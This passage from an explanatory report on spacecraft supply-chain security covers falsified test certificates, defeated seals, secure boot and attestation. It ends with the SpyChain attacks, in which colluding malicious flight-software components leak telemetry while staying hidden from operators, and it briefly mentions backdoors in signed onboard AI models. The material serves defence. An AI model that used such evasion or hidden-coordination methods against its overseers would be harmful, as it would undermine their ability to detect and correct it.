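where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. With two altered parts in the lot of 20, the chance rises to about 45%, and with four to about 72%. To have a 95% chance of finding a single altered part, the builder would have to open 19 of the 20.

Opening five parts gives the builder a 25% chance of finding the altered one, but it doesn't make that part less likely to fly. If the builder finds it, the other 19 were clean anyway. If the satellite needs ten of these parts, the altered one has a 50% chance of flying whether the builder opens five or none. The builder gains only the chance of a warning about the supplier, which may still be valuable for the next order.

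Sampling protects the satellite only when the lot contains more than one altered part, because finding one gives the builder a reason to reject the rest. With two altered parts, opening five parts from the lot reduces the chance that at least one of them flies from 76% to 50%. This assumes that the builder chooses the samples, because a dishonest supplier could send clean ones.

### The certificates behind two lost satellites

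For many materials, the supplier does the testing and the buyer receives only a certificate. NASA believes false certificates led to the loss of two of its satellites.

NASA launched the Orbiting Carbon Observatory (OCO) in February 2009 and Glory, a satellite meant to study airborne particles and the Sun's energy, in March 2011, both on Taurus XL rockets made by Orbital Sciences. NASA's *Overview of the Orbiting Carbon Observatory (OCO) Mishap Investigation Results* (2009) and NASA's *Overview of the Glory Mishap Investigation Results* describe nearly the same failure. On both flights the payload fairing, a two-part cover that protects the satellite during early flight, failed to separate, and neither satellite reached orbit. The rocket should drop the fairing once the air is thin enough. Aluminium joints hold the halves to each other and to the rocket. To release them, an explosive cord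 expands a steel tube inside each joint, which breaks the aluminium along its length. Thrusters then push the halves apart.

After the first failure, NASA investigators held 78 interviews and collected more than 2,000 documents. They named four possible causes, including a joint that had not broken completely. Engineers then made several changes, such as replacing the gas system that powered the thrusters, but the next Taurus flight, carrying Glory, failed too. This time an added pressure sensor showed that the gas system had worked and that the joint at the base had separated. Analysis suggested that a side joint had not broken fully near the nose. Without wreckage, the Glory board couldn't find the root cause, but it suspected that a rubber part inside the joint had sagged during the ascent.

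The aluminium came from Sapa Profiles, a manufacturer in Oregon. Technicians test such metal by stretching a sample until it breaks and recording how much stress it withstood and how far it stretched. The Department of Justice's *Deferred Prosecution Agreement* (2019), in which Sapa's parent company admitted the facts, describes two ways employees falsified these results.

From about 1996 to 2006, a plant manager and others altered handwritten forms, for example by changing a 1 into a 7, and an assistant typed the new numbers onto certificates. The manager, who was colourblind, sometimes used ink of a different colour from the original. At the main plant, laboratory supervisor Dennis Balius led a similar scheme on the company's computers from about 2002 to 2015. Technicians learned to turn failures into passes from instructions he had written for correcting typing errors. They also ran the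 testing machine too fast and slowed it down before customer visits and audits. Employees falsified about 2,019 results by hand and at least 4,126 by computer.

Staff raised concerns at least three times. One employee showed the handwritten changes to Balius, who was auditing that plant while running his own scheme. Months later the same employee reported them to the quality manager, who replied that new software would soon make handwritten changes impossible. In July 2014 a technician emailed the main plant's manager about faked tests. The plant manager asked the quality manager to speak to the technician, but the practice continued.

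NASA's inspector general subpoenaed the company in April 2013. The company first supplied black-and-white scans, in which the alterations were hard to see. When investigators asked for the original forms in 2014, the company's lawyers noticed the different colours of ink. The lawyers and the quality department discovered the computer scheme only in the summer of 2015. The computer scheme had continued throughout the internal investigation of the handwritten scheme.

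NASA puts the loss from the two missions at more than $700 million. The company made a profit of about $1.8 million on the orders with known falsified results. According to the Department of Justice's *Company Agrees to $46 Million Penalty for Falsifying Test Results*, the company agreed to pay $46 million to NASA, the Department of Defense and others, and Balius received three years in prison.

The manufacturer disputes that its metal caused the launch failures, and the settlement didn't resolve the question. NASA found that metal from a 2007 order failed strength tests despite a passing certificate, but nobody could recover the laboratory's original data for that order, so it's unclear whether someone altered them. The Glory board also found no evidence that anyone had done a detailed failure analysis of the joint. Faulty metal is a plausible cause, but better testing of the joint might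 have exposed the problem before launch.

Falsifying a test record is tampering even if the motive is a production bonus. It is one of the easier kinds to detect, because substandard metal has no trigger and will usually fail again when tested honestly. If customers had retested metal from one in 500 of the known computer alterations, they could have expected about eight failures. NASA says it can't retest every component, but a small random sample would have been enough to catch fraud on this scale.

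### Three sensors upside down

Honest employees can also sign for work that is wrong. On 2 July 2013, a Russian Proton-M rocket carrying three navigation satellites swung off course just after lift-off and crashed about 33 seconds later. *Russia's Proton crashes with a trio of navigation satellites* (Zak, 2013) reports that investigators examining the wreckage found that three of the six angular-velocity sensor units, which measure how fast the rocket turns, had been installed upside down. All three served the same axis, so the flight control system couldn't correct the error by majority vote.

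A technician had installed the units in November 2011 while working through hatches half a metre wide. The mounting plate had pins to guide each unit into position, but a unit could be forced on the wrong way round, and the cables still fitted. Marks on the recovered hardware matched those that investigators made when they repeated the mistake. The technician, a supervisor and a quality inspector had all signed the assembly log, but nobody was required to photograph the work.

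The electrical tests passed because the circuits worked. Interfax's *Incorrect installation of angular rate sensors behind July 2 Proton-M crash* (2013) reports the Russian space agency commission's conclusion that existing ground checks could not have detected the mistake. A rocket on the ground is hardly turning, so a sensor that measures turning will read almost zero either way up.

One more inspector might have caught it during assembly. The Investigative Committee of Russia found that a military representative used to monitor this step, but the head of the representative's office had removed it from the inspection list because of staff cuts and a long record without problems. The committee estimated the damage at more than five billion roubles and charged three workers with breaching safety rules and the military official with negligence.

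The investigators treated the installation as a mistake, but a deliberate wrong installation would have passed the same checks. Officials promised to photograph and film the whole assembly, and TASS's *Failure of three angular rate sensors confirmed as reason for Proton-M crash* reports that the commission ordered a redesign to make wrong installation impossible. Photographs are especially useful against tampering because someone who wasn't in the room can check them later.

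### One night with a Soviet spacecraft

Attackers can still tamper with a correctly assembled spacecraft on its way to the launch site. The best-documented case of secret access in transit involves a Soviet Luna spacecraft, which Americans called the Lunik. *The Kidnapping of the Lunik* (Finer, 1967) is an insider's account of the operation, and the CIA published an edited version in the 1990s.

The Soviet Union was displaying the spacecraft's upper stage in a touring exhibition. American intelligence officers had already examined it for about 24 hours after an earlier stop and found that it was a real production model, missing its engine and most of its electronics. They wanted a second look to record factory markings that would identify its makers.

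Soviet guards watched the exhibits day and night during the show, but they didn't escort the lorries that took them to the railway yard. A Soviet checker at the yard noted each crate as it arrived, but had no way to contact his colleagues at the exhibition. The CIA arranged for the Lunik to be the last load of the day. Its officers followed the lorry until they were sure it had no escort, then replaced the driver and took it to a rented salvage yard with a high fence. The checker waited a while, packed up his papers and went to supper.

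The team worked from about 7:30 in the evening until 4:00 the next morning. They climbed in through the roof of the crate, removed a cover with about 130 bolts, and photographed or copied the markings. They took their shoes off before climbing inside so they wouldn't scratch the metal. They also took away two electrical couplings for analysis. When the checker returned at 7:00, the lorry was waiting for him, and he put the crate on its train without showing surprise. Finer wrote that there was still no indication that the Soviets had found out.

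The CIA copied information and wasn't trying to sabotage the spacecraft, an exhibit with no engine. But a team with more than eight hours inside a working satellite could have swapped a unit. The Soviets had good guards at the exhibition and recorded each arrival, but nobody compared the crate's departure and arrival times. A telephone call between the two sites would probably have raised the alarm.

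### Seals, sensors and witnesses

Tamper-evident seals are meant to reveal this kind of access by showing that someone has opened a container. They range from adhesive tape to electronic devices, and most are too weak to keep anyone out. The inspector records each seal's number and appearance before shipment and checks them against that record on arrival.

Seals have done poorly in laboratory tests. In *Vulnerability assessment of passive tamper-indicating seals*, researchers at Los Alamos National Laboratory, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, examined 79 seals without electronics, some of them in use or under consideration for nuclear security. They learned to get past all 79 using quick, simple methods, and found that price was a poor guide to security. Los Alamos National Laboratory (1997) later reported 132 successful entries that left no evidence, on 94 kinds of seal, including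 expensive optical and electronic ones. After further studies, Johnston, Warner and colleagues still concluded in *New Tamper-Indicating Seals* (2006) that the seals used for cargo, warehouses and factories did not detect tampering reliably.

These tests measured whether specialists could get past a seal, so they don't show how often seals fail in everyday use. A dishonest warehouse worker with ten minutes and no practice might well leave marks. The tests are also at least two decades old, and the researchers thought that minor, cheap changes would greatly improve many of the seals. But anyone who tries to alter a satellite in transit is probably closer in skill to the Los Alamos team than to the warehouse worker, so an intact seal should give the owner only a little reassurance.

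Johnston and colleagues propose a different design, the anti-evidence seal. It stores secret information that the owner can check, and erases it as soon as it detects an opening. To hide the opening, an intruder has to recreate the erased information. An ordinary seal has to preserve evidence of an opening until somebody inspects it, and the intruder can try to remove that evidence in the meantime.

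Recorders in the shipping container can provide a second source of evidence. Spacecraft containers often carry instruments that log shocks, temperature and humidity, because a rough journey can damage the hardware. A light sensor could also detect an open lid, and a position tracker would have shown that the Lunik was in a salvage yard overnight. A recorder that transmits its readings during the journey is better than one that only stores them, since an intruder may be able to alter the stored log. The signal will still have gaps, for example inside an aircraft, and legitimate customs inspections will set off alarms when officers open the container. These sensors do not seem to have been publicly tested against skilled intruders in the way that seals have.

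Two-person custody means that nobody is alone with the hardware. Suppose one person misses or ignores 10% of intrusions. If a second person is equally reliable and independent of the first, together they will miss only 1%. If the second person just trusts the first, they will still miss 10%. The Proton's three signatures and the aluminium manufacturer's internal audit appeared to be independent checks but were not. It therefore makes sense to choose the two people from different organisations, such as the builder and the customer.

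The last safeguard is to repeat the pre-shipment tests on arrival and compare the results. Technicians can check serial numbers, weight, power use and stored software, and compare new photographs with old ones. This could reveal a missing coupling or a substituted unit, unless the substitute is a very good copy. It won't reveal an alteration made before the first tests, because both sets of results will include it.

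### At the launch site

A spacecraft becomes harder to guard at the launch site because people from more organisations may need access to it, including fuelling crews, launch company technicians and safety inspectors. An escort can watch what a visitor does, but may not understand what test equipment is doing once it is plugged in. The access log therefore needs to record the equipment and any files transferred, as well as people's names.

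Small satellites have an additional problem because many share a rocket. A rideshare integrator collects satellites from different customers, fits them into dispensers and attaches the dispensers to the rocket. The owner may hand over the satellite weeks before launch and have little or no access afterwards, while employees of the integrator and sometimes of other customers work nearby. The integrator has a strong commercial reason to prevent tampering, but the owner has to rely on its locks, cameras and staff checks. An owner can at least ask for a contract that gives it access to the camera footage and access log, and photograph the satellite in the dispenser before leaving.

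The most convenient way to tamper with a satellite may be through the external port that many satellites have for charging the battery, checking the satellite's condition and loading late software fixes. This port often has to stay within reach after the panels are closed. Depending on the design, someone who connects to it may be able to change software in a few minutes without disturbing the seals on the panels. For this reason, The Aerospace Corporation recommends combining physical controls with checks on the software.

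Builders can limit the risk by separating battery charging, which doesn't require a data connection, from the port's other functions, and by permanently disabling any debug port before shipment. Closing every data connection early would be safer, but it would prevent the team from fixing a bug found in the final week. If the port has to stay usable, two people can make the last planned connection together, compare the stored software with the approved copy, and then seal and photograph the cover. If anyone connects to the port again, they should repeat the comparison before launch.

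## Signatures, secure boot and attestation for firmware and model files

Technicians at a launch site can compare a satellite's stored software with the approved copy because they have both. In orbit, the satellite receives new files by radio and must check them itself before running them, which it can do using digital signatures. Signatures work well for detecting changes made by outsiders, but they offer little protection against tampering by the people or machines that produce the files.

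### Checksums, hashes and signatures

The simplest way to check a file is a checksum, a short number that a program calculates from the contents. Suppose a piece of firmware consists of the numbers 7, 2 and 9, and its checksum is the last digit of their sum, 8. If noise on a cable turns the 9 into a 4, the sum ends in 3 and the device detects the mismatch. But someone who changes the 9 to a 4 on purpose can also change the checksum to 3.

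Real devices often use CRC-32, a 32-bit checksum that misses only about one in 4.3 billion random corruptions. An attacker who alters a file can still compute a matching checksum, because the calculation is public and involves no secret.

A cryptographic hash function is a much stronger kind of checksum. SHA-256, for example, turns a file of any size into 256 bits, and changing one bit of the file changes about half of those bits. Nobody knows a practical way to make a second file with the same hash, and trying files at random would take about 2^256 attempts. A hash is a reliable check if the device got it from a source the attacker can't alter. If the hash arrives with the file, the attacker can replace both.

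A digital signature solves this problem with a pair of keys. The signer keeps a private key, which can make signatures, and gives everyone else a public key, which can only check them. Here is a toy version of RSA, a widely used method. The signer picks the prime numbers 3 and 11 and publishes their product, 33, along with the number 3. From the two primes, the signer works out a private key, 7. To sign a file whose hash is 4, the signer calculates

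4^7 = 16,384, which leaves a remainder of 16 when divided by 33

and attaches the 16 as the signature. Anyone can then check it using only the public numbers:

16^3 = 4,096, which leaves a remainder of 4 when divided by 33

This matches the file's hash. A forger would need the private key, and finding it means factoring 33 into its primes. That is easy for 33, but nobody has a practical method for factoring the numbers used in RSA-4096, which have more than 1,200 digits.

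A large quantum computer could forge conventional digital signatures. *AegisSat* (Li, Novruzov and colleagues, 2026), a security design for satellites that run AI models, therefore calls for quantum-resistant signatures in satellite chips. This is more urgent for satellites than for laptops because some satellites fly for 15 years and nobody can replace the part of the chip that checks the first signature.

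Very small satellites may need a method that takes less computation. *CSUM* (2024) proposes a scheme for CubeSats, a standard class of small satellite, that needs only hashing. The satellite stores a number, and the owner holds another number whose hash equals the stored one. To authorise an update, the owner disguises their number by combining it with a hash of the update and the stored number. The satellite can recover the owner's number only if the update has arrived unaltered. It then replaces its stored number with the recovered one, so it will not accept the same update twice.

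However, the stored number has to stay secret. Someone who read it before launch and later intercepted an update on its way to the satellite could authorise a different update. With ordinary signatures, an attacker who reads the satellite's memory finds only the public key, which can't sign anything.

### From the first instruction to the model file

Secure boot starts with the boot ROM, a small program that the manufacturer builds into the silicon and that nobody can rewrite. The processor has to trust this code without checking it. Each stage then checks the next one before running it.

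When the flight computer on the coastal satellite described earlier powers up, its boot ROM reads the first-stage bootloader from flash memory, along with a signature and a public key. An attacker who can write to the flash memory could replace the key, so the ROM checks the key first. It hashes the key and compares the result with a hash stored in the chip's eFuses, fuses that the builder can blow only once. Storing a 384-bit hash takes less than a tenth of the fuses that a full 4,096-bit key would. If the hashes match, the ROM uses the key to check the signature, and runs the bootloader if the signature is valid.

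The bootloader checks the operating system and the FPGA's bitstream in the same way. The operating system checks the flight application, and the application checks the ship-detecting model before passing it to the AI accelerator. If one stage skips its check, nothing after it is protected. A team could easily forget to check the model, because it looks like data even though it determines which images the satellite sends to Earth.

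Signing a model is mostly like signing a program, with two complications. First, the team usually has to convert a trained model to fit the accelerator, which changes the file and invalidates any earlier signature. The converted version therefore needs its own signature, and the team must also trust the conversion software. Second, the model depends on smaller files, such as the list that matches its outputs to labels like "ship" and "cloud". Swapping two labels would ruin the results without changing the model. Signing a single list of every file's hash is therefore safer than signing the model alone.

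Secure boot takes time and power. *Cybersecurity of High-Altitude Platform Stations* (2025), a paper on aircraft and balloons that stay in the stratosphere, says the checks lengthen start-up significantly, though running several at once reduces the delay. A spacecraft that restarts unexpectedly may drift until its software is running again, so its builder has to measure this delay.

The builder also has to decide what happens if a check fails. A laptop can refuse to start, but a satellite that does so is lost. The usual solution is a golden image, a tested copy of the software in memory that updates can't overwrite. A watchdog timer, which restarts the computer unless the software regularly resets the timer, can switch to this copy when a new version hangs. However, the golden image came through the same supply chain as everything else. *SatBleed* warns that operators can't assume even a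 satellite's fallback software is trustworthy.

Secure boot has two other limits. It checks code only as the computer loads it, so it won't detect an attacker later exploiting a bug in the running program, or a single-event upset changing the program in memory. It also depends on the honesty of whoever blew the fuses. A dishonest worker at the programming station could install the hash of a different key, and the chip would then require code to be signed with that key. Where the chip allows it, the builder can read the fuses on delivery and compare them with its own record.

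### The reaction wheel that checked only a CRC

The flight computer's secure boot doesn't protect the peripherals, which have their own processors. One example of the risk is a reaction wheel made by CubeSpace, a South African supplier of pointing systems for small satellites.

WaterISAC's *CISA ICS Advisories, Additional Alerts, Updates, and Bulletins* (2026) records that the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published an advisory on the company's CW0057 wheel on 2 July 2026. The advisory, ICSA-26-183-02, covers CVE-2026-13743, which a researcher named Anthony Rose reported, according to the public vulnerability record in Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-13743* (2026). Firmware before version 5.0.20 checked updates only with CRC-32, so anyone with physical access to the wheel could load malicious firmware without a password or key. A CYSAT headline pointed out that this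 check wasn't a signature, which is more accurate than the record's title, which refers to improper verification of a signature.

Sources give three different severity scores, all from the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which runs from 0 to 10.

| Score | Rating | Basis |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 6.1 | Medium | CVSS version 3 |
| 5.2 | Medium | CVSS version 4, without adjustment for known attacks |
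| 3.3 | Low | CVSS version 4, adjusted because exploitation has gone no further than a proof of concept |

Security Arsenal's *CVE-2026-13743* (2026) gives the score of 6.1, Positive Technologies' *PT-2026-55283* (2026) gives 5.2, and the vulnerability record gives 3.3. Both version 4 scores are based on high possible harm to the wheel and no harm to any other system. The second rating seems too low, because the wheel's purpose is to turn the satellite. An operator should probably treat the flaw as more serious than "low" suggests.

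CubeSpace considers the practical risk low because an attacker needs physical access to the wheel and the owner can repair it afterwards. The program that loads the firmware is separate from the firmware, so it can reinstall a good copy. Security Arsenal contradicts this by warning that an attacker could permanently disable the wheel, but the vulnerability record is the better source. OffSeq, a company that tracks vulnerabilities, had found no evidence of real attacks by 14 November 2026.

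These are fair points, but they are less reassuring for a satellite than for an office printer, because so many people have access to the wheel before launch. Reinstalling good firmware also helps only if the operator suspects a problem, and firmware with a trigger may give no reason for suspicion until the middle of a manoeuvre.

Version 5.0.20 adds secure boot with real signatures, but CubeSpace ships it switched off and says that full protection requires the "fully immutable" mode. Positive Technologies and OffSeq both recommend upgrading without mentioning that secure boot must be turned on. An operator who followed their advice would have a wheel that appears fixed by its version number but still accepts unsigned firmware. The builder therefore needs to record the mode as well as the version, and to test that a spare wheel rejects unsigned firmware.

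Once such a setting is permanent, a team that loses its private key or has installed the wrong public key may never be able to update the device again. Rehearsing the procedure on a spare is a better response to this risk than leaving the protection off.

### Attestation: asking a device what it has loaded

Nobody on the ground can see secure boot happen inside the device, but attestation gives the operator evidence of what the device loaded. *RFC 9334*, an attestation architecture from the internet standards body IETF, separates the attester (here the satellite) from the verifier (here the ground). The exchange has four steps.

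1. While the satellite starts up, each stage hashes the next one before running it and adds the result to a protected register. A common rule is: new value = hash(old value, hash of the next stage). Later code can add to the register but can't restore an earlier value without a restart.
2. During a radio contact, the ground sends a nonce, which is a fresh random number.
3. A protected part of the satellite signs the nonce and the register's contents together, using a private key that other software can't read.
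4. The ground checks the signature and the nonce, then compares the measurements with the values it expects for approved software.

The nonce prevents a compromised satellite from replaying a reply it sent before it was altered. The signature also has to identify the particular satellite. Otherwise, a compromised satellite could forward the request to an unaltered satellite of the same design and return that satellite's reply. *Session Attestation for Unmodified TLS Services in Confidential Virtual Machines* (2026) makes a related point about cloud servers, where users have to confirm that the attested machine is the one they are connected to.

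Attestation replies should be small enough to send during a short contact. An RSA-4096 signature is 512 bytes, so a reply might be about 1,000 bytes. Even at a slow 9,600 bits per second, sending it takes less than a second of a ten-minute pass. A quantum-resistant signature of about 3,300 bytes would take about three seconds. Attestation is harder in deep space, because a request and its reply can take more than 40 minutes when Mars is far from Earth. Li and colleagues list attestation for spacecraft without live contact as an unsolved problem.

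In low orbit, the greater difficulty is the age of the measurements. The IETF's architecture allows a device to store values from start-up and sign them when a nonce arrives. The signature is then fresh, but if the satellite last restarted 40 days ago, operators learn only what it loaded then. The reply won't reveal an attacker who has since taken over a running program. The satellite can measure its memory again just before replying, which uses power and processor time. The operator can also restart the computer before an important manoeuvre, but restarting carries its own risk.

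Ground operators also need an up-to-date list of expected values. Suppose a satellite has ten components, each with two acceptable versions. If one register combines the measurements of all ten, there are 2^10, or 1,024, acceptable results. If the satellite reports each component separately, operators need only 20 values and can see which component doesn't match.

### When the measuring part is compromised

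All of this assumes that an attacker does not control the measuring component. An attacker who controls it can run malicious code but sign the hash of the approved version, and the reply will look valid. The IETF therefore requires systems to isolate the measuring component from the software it measures and to protect the signing key. It also warns that attackers can forge replies if they compromise the factory process that installs the keys.

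*ASSURED* (2018), a paper on updating small embedded devices, describes an earlier design called SMART that provides isolation. SMART keeps the measuring code and its key in read-only memory. Fixed circuits let only that code read the key and prevent other programs from interrupting the code. Purely software-based attestation needs no special circuits, but according to *ASSURED*, it is unsuitable for realistic remote use.

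*WEPWAWET-CORE* (2026) presents an FPGA design that signs commands between avionics units. Each FPGA generates its own key pair from random noise on the chip and never lets the processor read the private key. The ground signs certificates for the public keys, and in tests each unit accepted the other's certificate and rejected copies with one altered bit. These are strong results for key protection, but the paper states that the design does not achieve remote attestation, because a compromised processor could replace the bitstream or the file that holds the ground's public key. A remote verifier would then have no evidence that a key came from the genuine circuit.

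Generating keys on the satellite at least prevents factory workers from copying them. *SpaceTEE* (2017) goes further and proposes creating the key only after launch, so that nobody can steal it on the ground. The satellite broadcasts its public key, and users accept it once enough ground stations agree on what they received. Satellites that pass within sight of each other can also vouch for each other's keys. However, the chip and code that generate the key are still made on the ground, and a Trojan in the random number generator, like the one Becker and colleagues built, could make the key predictable.

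The IETF describes composite devices, in which one lead unit collects replies from the others and passes them on. On a satellite, the flight computer would be the natural lead. If a peripheral such as the star tracker has its own measuring circuit and key, and signs the ground's nonce itself, a compromised flight computer can block its reply but can't forge it. A peripheral without these features can only send back a copy of its firmware, and malicious firmware could send a clean copy. The useful check for such a peripheral is to read its memory chip directly before assembly, without going through its processor.

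### AegisSat

Li and colleagues at the Technical University of Darmstadt tried to combine these protections in one design for chips that put ordinary processors and an FPGA on the same piece of silicon. They surveyed about 40 studies of onboard AI and found that such chips were widely used and that none of the studies dealt systematically with the platform's security.

AegisSat has four parts. Secure boot checks the firmware, bitstreams and AI models. Isolation divides the processor into a secure side, which handles keys and checks updates, and a normal side, which runs the AI. Hardware firewalls also limit what the FPGA's circuits can reach. Updates need signatures, sequence numbers and timestamps, and new AI models must also pass a behavioural test. If an update fails, the satellite returns to a known-good (golden) image.

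The isolation is important because AegisSat's threat model assumes the attacker is a paying customer on a shared satellite, with permission to upload bitstreams and models. A signature can verify which customer sent a file, but not whether that customer intends harm. AegisSat therefore also scans new circuits for malicious features before loading them and confines each customer to a separate region of the FPGA.

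The researchers built a partial version on a ZCU102, a development board with a chip from the Zynq UltraScale+ family, the most common in their survey. They burned a hash of their public key into the chip's fuses, enabled secure boot and divided the FPGA into one fixed region and two replaceable ones. One program simulated the ground station and sent encrypted bitstreams over an emulated radio link. Another, running on the secure side of the processor, decrypted and checked the bitstreams, then had the FPGA load them.

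Over 25 timed updates for each replaceable region, the average was 495 milliseconds for a very small image-classifying circuit and 528 milliseconds for a circuit that shifts bits left or right. Half a second is negligible in practice, because sending a 5-megabyte file over a 1-megabit-per-second radio link would take 40 seconds.

The experiment shows that the pieces can work together on a real chip, but not that they stop attacks, because Li and colleagues report no attempt to load a forged, altered or outdated file. They also report no test of the golden image and no results from the scan for malicious circuits. They describe the overhead of the cryptography as minimal but give no times for the same updates without it, so readers can't work out how much of the half second is due to security. They don't report power use either, which could matter more than time on a small satellite.

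The image-classifying circuit took an input of only six by six values, far smaller than a useful ship detector would need. A convincing follow-up would use a realistic model, test it with damaged, forged and outdated updates, and cut the power halfway through a valid update.

### What a valid signature leaves open

A valid signature shows that someone with the private key signed exactly this file. Malicious code can still arrive with a valid signature in several ways, and attestation reveals only some of them. The table assumes that the satellite's measuring component reports accurately and that ground operators have their own list of approved versions.

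| What happened | Would attestation reveal it? | Main remedy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The vendor signed its own malicious code | No, the code matches the vendor's expected value | Independent analysis, and limits on what the device can do |
| A thief signed code with a stolen key | Yes, its hash is not on the approved list | Approval by several people, and a way to retire keys |
| An attacker altered the build system | No, the expected value comes from the same build | Reproducible builds |
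| Someone reinstalled an old version | Yes, the hash belongs to the old version | Version counters |

**Malicious vendors.** The company that signs the firmware, or one of its employees, may have tampered with it. The Aerospace Corporation's *SV-SP-9* sets requirements for assessing all software and firmware. An assessment can involve reading the code, running it under observation or examining the compiled program, and the team should repeat it when updates arrive. Examining the compiled program without source code is slow and may well miss a carefully hidden trigger. The same problem applies to AI models, since a correctly signed model can contain a backdoor introduced during training.

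Because analysis can fail, it also makes sense to limit what a malicious device could do. *SatBleed* suggests that the device that carries out a command should check its signature. A thruster controller, for example, could accept only signed commands that are valid once or for a short period. Malicious firmware in a radio could then still block a command to fire the thrusters, but it couldn't forge one.

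**Stolen keys.** Stuxnet's makers signed some of its drivers with keys stolen from two Taiwanese hardware companies, so the signatures were valid. To make theft harder, a company can keep its signing key in a hardware security module, a device that signs files without releasing the key, and require two people to approve each signature. A satellite can also require two signatures on every update, one from the vendor and one from the operator, so that a thief would have to steal from both.

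If a key leaks, the satellite has to stop accepting it. Computers on Earth can check online whether a certificate is still valid, but *Toward Space-Based Public Key Systems* (2026) notes that this needs a live connection, which a spacecraft often lacks. It is better to install a spare public key before launch, along with a command that retires the first. The operator should store the spare private key separately from the first, and the command should require the spare's signature so that someone who steals the first key can't use the command to lock the operator out.

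A build system turns source code into the finished program. In an attack discovered in 2020, intruders altered the build system of the software company SolarWinds, which then signed the malicious program and distributed it to thousands of customers. The source code was clean, so reading it would not have revealed the change.

With a reproducible build, anyone who compiles the same source with the same tools gets a bit-for-bit identical file. Programmers first have to remove harmless differences, such as those caused by the time of compilation or the order in which the tools read files. Two teams can then build the flight software on separate machines and compare hashes. If the hashes differ, something is wrong with at least one machine, or the build isn't yet fully reproducible. The comparison won't reveal malicious source code, or a malicious compiler that both teams use. A buyer without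 the source can't rebuild the firmware itself, but it can ask the vendor to let an independent laboratory do so.

Training an AI model is much harder to reproduce. Computers round the results of arithmetic, so the order of operations can change the answer. In a common number format, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. The processors that train models often add numbers in a varying order, and over millions of steps the differences can grow into a noticeably different file. A second team can more easily repeat the final conversion for the accelerator and check that the conversion added nothing.

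Inventories help with the pieces that nobody can rebuild. A software bill of materials lists every library and tool in a program, with versions and hashes. A model inventory can do the same for the training data, the general-purpose model the team started from and the conversion software. If someone discovers that a popular library was malicious for three weeks in March, an operator with good inventories can find the affected satellites in minutes. Without them, the operator may have to ask dozens of suppliers, some of which no longer exist. An inventory doesn't detect tampering by itself, and whoever writes it could falsify it, so the buyer should compare at least some of the hashes with the delivered files.

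A flawed version of the firmware keeps its valid signature after the vendor fixes the flaw, so an attacker can reinstall it and use the flaw. To prevent this, the device stores the lowest version number it will accept in a counter, which it raises after an update. Fuses suit this counter because nobody can reset them, but they run out. A counter with 32 fuses allows 32 increases, so an operator shouldn't use one up for every retrained model.

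Version counters can conflict with the golden image. Suppose a satellite runs version 7 and its golden image is version 1. If the counter rejects everything before version 7, the golden image won't start when the satellite needs it. If the golden image is exempt, an attacker who can make version 7 crash repeatedly can bring back version 1 with all its known flaws. A sensible compromise is to exempt the golden image but limit it to the few functions needed to point the solar panels at the Sun, talk to the ground and install a signed update. This leaves fewer flaws to exploit and still lets the operator recover the satellite.

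## Why malicious components pass integration tests, and how to test for them

If a vendor has signed its own malicious firmware, the builder's next chance to notice is the integration test.

Integration tests start from a list of requirements. For example, a star tracker may be required to report the satellite's orientation once a second and stop on command. Engineers write down the result they expect, and the component passes if the actual result matches. *JSC's Experience with core Flight System (cFS)* (Swartwout, 2025) lists the evidence that NASA requires to certify safety-critical flight code. Much of it is also based on requirements, such as a table that links each requirement to code and tests.

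Passing integration tests shows that a component does what its specification requires, but gives very little evidence about what else it might do. A builder can require that a star tracker never send false data, but no finite number of tests can confirm that it meets this requirement.

Coverage-gap analysis, which is on Swartwout's list, is more promising. It looks for code that no test has run, which should include any dormant malicious code. But the untested code in a vendor's compiled program also includes plenty of innocent code for handling rare faults.

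### cFS and NOS3

Most research on this problem uses two pieces of free NASA software. One is the core Flight System (cFS), a framework for flight software that more than 40 NASA missions have used, according to Swartwout. It divides the software into applications, often one for each peripheral, which communicate over a shared message channel called the software bus. An application publishes a message under an identifying number, and every application subscribed to that number receives it.

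The bus checks a message's format but not who sent it. In *Trust Without Boundaries*, Vanlyssel, Roman and colleagues (2026) found that any application can restart another, change the spacecraft's clock, erase log entries or write new ones in another application's name. They simulated five kinds of abuse with one malicious application, and each of the 18 components they examined was exposed to at least one. This design is reasonable if one team writes all the software, but much less so if the applications come from a dozen vendors.

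Other frameworks have similar weaknesses. Vanlyssel and colleagues reviewed four, mostly by reading their documentation, and found that none requires permission checks on every request between applications. Two of them, KubOS and the European Space Agency's NanoSat MO Framework, run applications as separate processes, which gives some isolation. Individual missions may add protections that the documentation doesn't mention.

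NASA is working on the problem. *AerLock* (Singh, Pollack and Schoening, 2026) presents an optional addition to cFS that lets the sending application seal each message cryptographically and the receiving application verify it. This could stop one component from impersonating another, but it wouldn't stop a malicious star tracker from sealing its own false data. Because cFS applications share the same memory, a malicious one might also be able to read another's key.

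The second piece of software is NOS3, the NASA Operational Simulator for Space Systems. It runs cFS on an ordinary computer, with software models in place of the radio, thrusters and sensors. It also includes COSMOS, a ground control program that displays telemetry as an operator would see it.

### SpyChain's five attacks

In October 2025, *SpyChain* described five attacks in NOS3. In each, malicious applications copy the satellite's telemetry and transmit it over the satellite's own radio to an unauthorised listener. University of New Mexico researchers built the applications from an example component that comes with NOS3, which made the applications look like ordinary vendor software. In the last three attacks, one component detects a trigger and signals a second component to transmit.

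| Attack | Malicious components | Trigger | How they coordinate | Hidden, in the researchers' judgement |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | One | Countdown from start-up | Not needed | No |
| 2 | One | Satellite navigation data | Not needed | No |
| 3 | Two | Countdown from start-up | Message on the bus | No |
| 4 | Two | Satellite navigation data | Message on the bus | No |
| 5 | Two | Satellite navigation data | Temporary file | Yes |

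All five passed integration, but the researchers considered only the fifth hidden from both pre-launch analysis and operators. The first two keep all the malicious code in one program, where a careful analysis might find it. The third and fourth split the code between programs, but the message that coordinates them crosses the bus, where an operator might notice it. The fifth coordinates through a temporary file that operators on the ground can't see.

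These ratings are judgements, because the researchers didn't run the analyses they mention. The paper is also inconsistent about the third and fourth attacks. It counts the bus messages as a sign of attack, but says elsewhere that operators couldn't tell them from routine activity.

Besides stealing telemetry, the malicious components could crash the flight software in a way that looked like an ordinary bug, or send the ground a false warning of falling pressure in a propellant line.

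The Aerospace Corporation added the two-component technique to SPARTA, its catalogue of attacks. The entry, *Component Collusion* (2025), describes malicious components that work together and each seem harmless when examined alone. Such components are hard to test for, but SpyChain's look more suspicious than this definition suggests. The transmitting component sends data directly to the radio, which a camera or a temperature sensor has no reason to do.

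*SpyChain* also proposes three defences.

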